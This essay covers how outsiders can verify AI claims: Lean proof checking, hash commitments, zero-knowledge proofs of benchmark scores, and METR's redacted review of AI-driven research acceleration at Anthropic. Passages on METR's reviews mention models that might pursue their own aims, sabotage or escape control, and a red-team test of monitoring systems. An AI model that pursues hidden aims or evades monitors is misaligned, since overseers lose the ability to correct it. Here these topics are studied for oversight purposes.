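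A proof could also rest on a hidden assumption. Lean lets authors add axioms, so someone could assume the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" it in one line. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but nobody has to trust it, since others can repeat the checks without it. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs were wrong.

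Mathematicians know the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Alberto Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

The code also can't show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, he began with a simpler version of the problem and then steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He also said that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof therefore shows what an expert mathematician and a model can do together, but it is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone or with someone who knew less mathematics.

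### Committing to a result before revealing it

A company may want to keep a result secret now and prove later that it had the result on a certain date. Scientists once used anagrams for this. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs.

The modern method uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The company publishes the string now and the file later. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the result matches the published string.

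If the file contains only a whole-number test score from 0 to 100, an outsider can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it. It also needs to publish the hash somewhere it can't change the date.

The method takes almost no effort, but it proves only that the file existed by that date. A training method described in the file may not work. A company could also publish a separate hash for every possible outcome of ten pass-or-fail tests, which takes 1,024 files, and later reveal only the correct one. To rule this out, it should publish all its hashes in one public register and promise to reveal every file by a fixed date. If it never reveals a file, readers should usually assume that the prediction failed.

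This would help with claims like Pachocki's about a possible burst of pretraining advances by 2027. OpenAI could commit now to a forecast of its pretraining loss, including the computing power it expects to use, and reveal it at the end of next year. In the meantime, competitors would learn nothing and the company couldn't change the forecast. Outsiders would still need some way to check the loss OpenAI reported.

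### Proving a score without showing the model

A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof could provide that check. It lets a company prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers it used. For a benchmark score, the private numbers are the model's parameters.

The company first publishes a commitment to the parameters, similar to a hash, so that it can't switch models later. Someone else then supplies the questions. The company runs the model and writes the calculation as a huge set of equations, roughly one for each addition and multiplication. It then produces a short proof that parameters matching the commitment satisfy all the equations and lead to the stated answers.

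The verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation because the method turns the equations into polynomials. If any step is wrong, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d values, so if the verifier tests one value picked at random from N possible ones:

chance of missing a false claim ≤ d/N

If d is about a billion (2^30) and N is 2^250, the chance is less than one in 10^66. The company must commit to the polynomials before it learns which value the verifier will test.

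Producing the proof is expensive. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues introduced zkLLM, a system that took just under 15 minutes on one graphics processor to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. If a leading model is 100 times as large, its answers are ten times as long, and the time grows in proportion, each answer would take about 250 hours to prove. A test of 500 questions would take 125,000 processor-hours, or $250,000 at $2 an hour. Newer methods may be cheaper, but the largest models may need much more memory than this estimate allows for.

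A valid zero-knowledge proof would stop a company from inventing a score, but it would not have settled most of the disputes over scores so far. The company might have trained the model on the test questions, or proved the score of only the best of 27 variants. The model it sells might differ from the one it tested, unless it also publishes proofs for the answers it gives customers. When OpenAI and Epoch AI got different scores for o3 on FrontierMath, proofs could have confirmed both scores without explaining the gap between them.

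### Work with no answer to check

A verified proof settles some claims about AI for good. For example, the claim that language models would never help prove a major theorem has been shown to be false. The successes of 2026 came from many areas of mathematics and most took little computing, so they are also strong evidence that models will soon prove more theorems.

Results that anyone can check are much weaker evidence about how well a model does work that is harder to check, partly because a checker lets people use a model that is usually wrong. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 1% of tries. With 500 independent tries and a perfect checker, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and the checker will identify it. Now suppose the model writes company plans, 1% of them are good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the good plans but also 10% of the bad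 ones. Only about 8% of the accepted plans will be good.

Checkable answers also make training easier, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof automatically. A model may therefore improve much faster at mathematics than at management. Similarly, Gemini 4 Carbon gained far more from extra reasoning on mathematical questions than on visual ones.

Suppose a reader gives a 20% probability to the claim that OpenAI's unreleased model can also run a company. Suppose the reader also thinks the model would produce results like those of October with probability 0.9 if it can run a company, and 0.8 if it is good only at work that software can check. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so the results raise the probability only to 22%. Several hundred more theorems would hardly raise it further, because they are likely under either explanation.

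To learn whether the model can run a company, someone would have to give it that kind of work and observe the results, including any failures. Outsiders can't do this with an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

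## Outside reviewers who see confidential data

A developer that won't release a model can still let an outside reviewer examine its records and report to the public. Readers then have more than the developer's word, but they must trust the reviewer. That trust is justified only if the reviewer saw the relevant records, understood them, had no strong reason to please the developer, and was free to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

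The reader who was at 27% after an insider endorsed a company's claim should move to 75% if a reviewer then confirms it, assuming the reviewer would confirm a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.1. But there may be a one-in-four chance that the company showed the reviewer only favourable records, in which case the reviewer would confirm a false claim as readily as a true one. The overall probability of confirming a false claim is then 27.5%, and the reader should move only to 52%, so this moderate doubt about access removes about half of the increase.

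### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the evaluation group that analysed OpenAI's loss data, had what it called unprecedented access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for computing power and staffing, and the company's forecasts for a future model.

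One especially useful record was the date each model became available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that these dates let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

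*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

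The main evidence the reviewers could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Someone with only the index therefore couldn't rule out that Anthropic had hardly sped up.

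The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the comparison with rivals is misleading and 1.9 may be the better figure.

On the second question, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Some interviews fit this. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's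 Slack, staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the main finding significant despite these limits but, like METR, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

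METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

Such a right lets readers tell, as they can here, whether a redaction hides a supplier's name or the main reason for the conclusion. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting most of the current speed-up to AI are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. Outsiders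 can therefore argue about the 1.9, but they have to take the 80% and the lack of bottlenecks on trust.

In the published version, one employee's remark reads "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". Outsiders can't judge whether METR was right to put more weight on AI, because they don't know what the rival explanation was.

If all the evidence had been published, other experts could have weighed it for themselves, though this might not have settled the argument. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. METR conceded that readers must currently rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

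Redactions don't always matter this much. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato said none of this had affected its conclusions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared two versions of the same document, which outsiders could not have done without access. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because models were scoring too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

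According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

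The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. If the error in the 1.97 estimate were symmetrical, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, though hardly to a level as low as "not yet" implies.

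The number 2 matters because it appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. As Cotra summarises the policy, the company crosses a threshold when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

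Cotra read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had now crossed the threshold. The same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The published index isn't enough to determine which description was right, because 1.9 is slightly below 2 and the interval extends well to either side. The claim that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold depends on METR's overall judgement, and so partly on the redacted evidence.

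### Refitting the public graph

Outsiders quickly tried other ways of analysing the published scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. METR had argued that a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview couldn't explain the data by itself. dprkay found that a jump followed by a steeper line fitted well, with progress 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before. The figure was 1.69 if the steeper line began ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to learn to use Mythos. So a jump explains part of the acceleration, but not all of it.

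With the Mythos models left out, the other recent models were improving by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year of the higher-scoring Mythos line. This result is stranger because the lower line would soon cross the upper one if both rates continued, so at least one must change. dprkay suggests that the smaller models may be catching up because Anthropic can train them on Mythos's outputs, and guesses that progress is now about twice as fast as before but was nearer 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

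Knowing how much compute went into Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would help test the idea of a jump. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures, but readers have only its sentence ruling out faster growth in compute. dprkay couldn't tell whether that sentence excluded a single large increase or only a steeper trend. The error bars are also wide enough that the apparent bend could be partly noise.

nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, notes that the bend is visible in Epoch AI's public index without any internal models. Epoch AI itself had attributed the acceleration it found in April to reasoning models. METR may have been able to test this explanation, since it saw data on reinforcement learning. But because it already accepts that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025, the dispute is about what has kept progress fast since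 then, and the redactions cover METR's reasons on exactly that point.

Cotra approached the finding from another direction, by asking how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. Computing power is growing no faster than before, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

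rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first, and notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls. The agreement is weak support because the calculation allows a wide range of answers, and because the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

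Forecasters also used the assessment. Before it, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in his group, a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would arrive before 2029. Within a week of the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought such AI was likely to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

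Lifland and colleagues combined METR's estimate that progress had doubled in speed with its estimate that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. If causes of acceleration multiply, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But if the true acceleration is a factor of 1.4 and AI is responsible for half of it, AI's contribution is only 1.4^0.5, or about 1.2. The published evidence doesn't rule that out. They may be right to trust METR's judgement, but they moved their forecasts by about a year because of a guess whose basis they couldn't see.

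### When METR disagreed

METR's earlier reviews give some idea of how much weight its agreement deserves. In the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Before agreeing, METR read the drafts with and without redactions and asked for more evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in a similar report on Opus 4.6 generally clear. Anthropic had revised that report, so METR reviewed both versions and explained how its two reviews differed.

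METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR replied that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse answers, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

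In its May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR hadn't considered whether leaving this evidence out of the report was appropriate.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The METR reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had seen only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

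METR's willingness to publish these criticisms makes its agreement more informative, because approval from a reviewer who would approve anything is not evidence. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all these cases, except perhaps the March review, where it praised the presentation of the evidence. It may have agreed because the risk was low, but the absence of a disaster wouldn't confirm that, since a model with a 5% chance of causing one usually wouldn't. METR's criticisms of the arguments are easier to check, because people can look at the survey and see whether somebody miscounted an answer.

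### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic invited METR, and a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, show how much this can matter. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions, and auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were over it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as under the limit.

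METR has less reason to please the company it reviews than those auditors had, because it takes no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Donations pay for the rest, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR needs companies to invite it back, which could make it too gentle. It also needs donors to think the topic it studies is important. The new money will fund several projects, including one that tracks AI's role in improving AI, so a dramatic finding could also help METR.

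The finding did not clearly hurt Anthropic either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September about AI building the next generation of AI, and an acceleration supports that warning. It also suggests to investors that the company's research is going well. It is harder to argue that Anthropic wanted to hear the criticism of the August report.

Few organisations have both the expertise and the companies' trust. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. In October it reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. The testers found new weaknesses both times. If METR has a blind spot, all its reviews will probably share it. A second team with the same data could reveal it, but secrets might leak from every extra reviewer. METR reported two security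 incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Standards, laws and subpoenas

Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both said they support giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. This wouldn't by itself change who chooses the reviewer or who controls the redactions.

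If audits were graded, readers would at least know how thorough a review was. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed assurance levels ranging from a limited audit over a fixed period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR worked largely from records and interviews that Anthropic provided, so its assessment would fall far below the top level.

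*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. An official-looking grade could give people more confidence than the science justifies. The objection is strong for misalignment but weaker for facts such as how much computing power a model used or when employees began using it, so auditors could start with those.

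*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a leading AI conference limit what authors may conclude from hidden evidence. Authors would list each safety claim and the material needed to check it. They could make the claim at full strength if they published the material, or with qualifications if they showed it only to a confidential panel. If they showed it to nobody, they could mention the claim as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or safe to release.

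The rule is appealing because a company could keep its secrets and would only have to claim less. Under the rule, Anthropic couldn't have used "not yet by a factor of 2" to support a claim about its threshold unless a panel had seen the private estimate. But Anthropic published that phrase in its own risk report, which no conference reviews. A company that disliked the rule could keep publishing its most important claims on its website.

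California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are made in good faith. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

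SB 53 has no specific rule about disclosing how much AI is speeding up research, and the public can't see the summaries sent to the state. Its definition of a frontier model may also be too narrow, since it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer. If the state counts operations as he does, Anthropic could release some of the world's most capable models without the law requiring a report on them.

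Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over misleading statements. They generally don't have to prove intent if the statement was in the document that registered the shares. American courts have also held that warning that something "may" happen can be misleading if it already has, so the difference between "may imminently meet" and "has met" could matter a great deal. But this law protects people who lose money on shares, and a danger to the public might not lower the share price. The threat of lawsuits may also lead lawyers to make every statement vaguer.

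Congress could demand to see the confidential evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and Mowshowitz agrees that Congress should want to see the full METR report. A committee could question Anthropic's staff under oath about the redacted passages. It would need technical experts to interpret the answers, and its members might leak what they learn. If Congress subpoenaed only Anthropic, other companies would learn that inviting a reviewer leads to a subpoena, so Congress should make the same demand of Anthropic's main rivals.

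Setting a date for lifting the redactions would require much less. Training details that would help competitors today may be worth little to them in two years. METR could publish a hash of its full report now, and Anthropic could agree to release each redacted passage at the end of 2028 unless it persuaded an independent panel that the passage was still dangerous. Readers could then check whether the hidden evidence justified METR's 80%.
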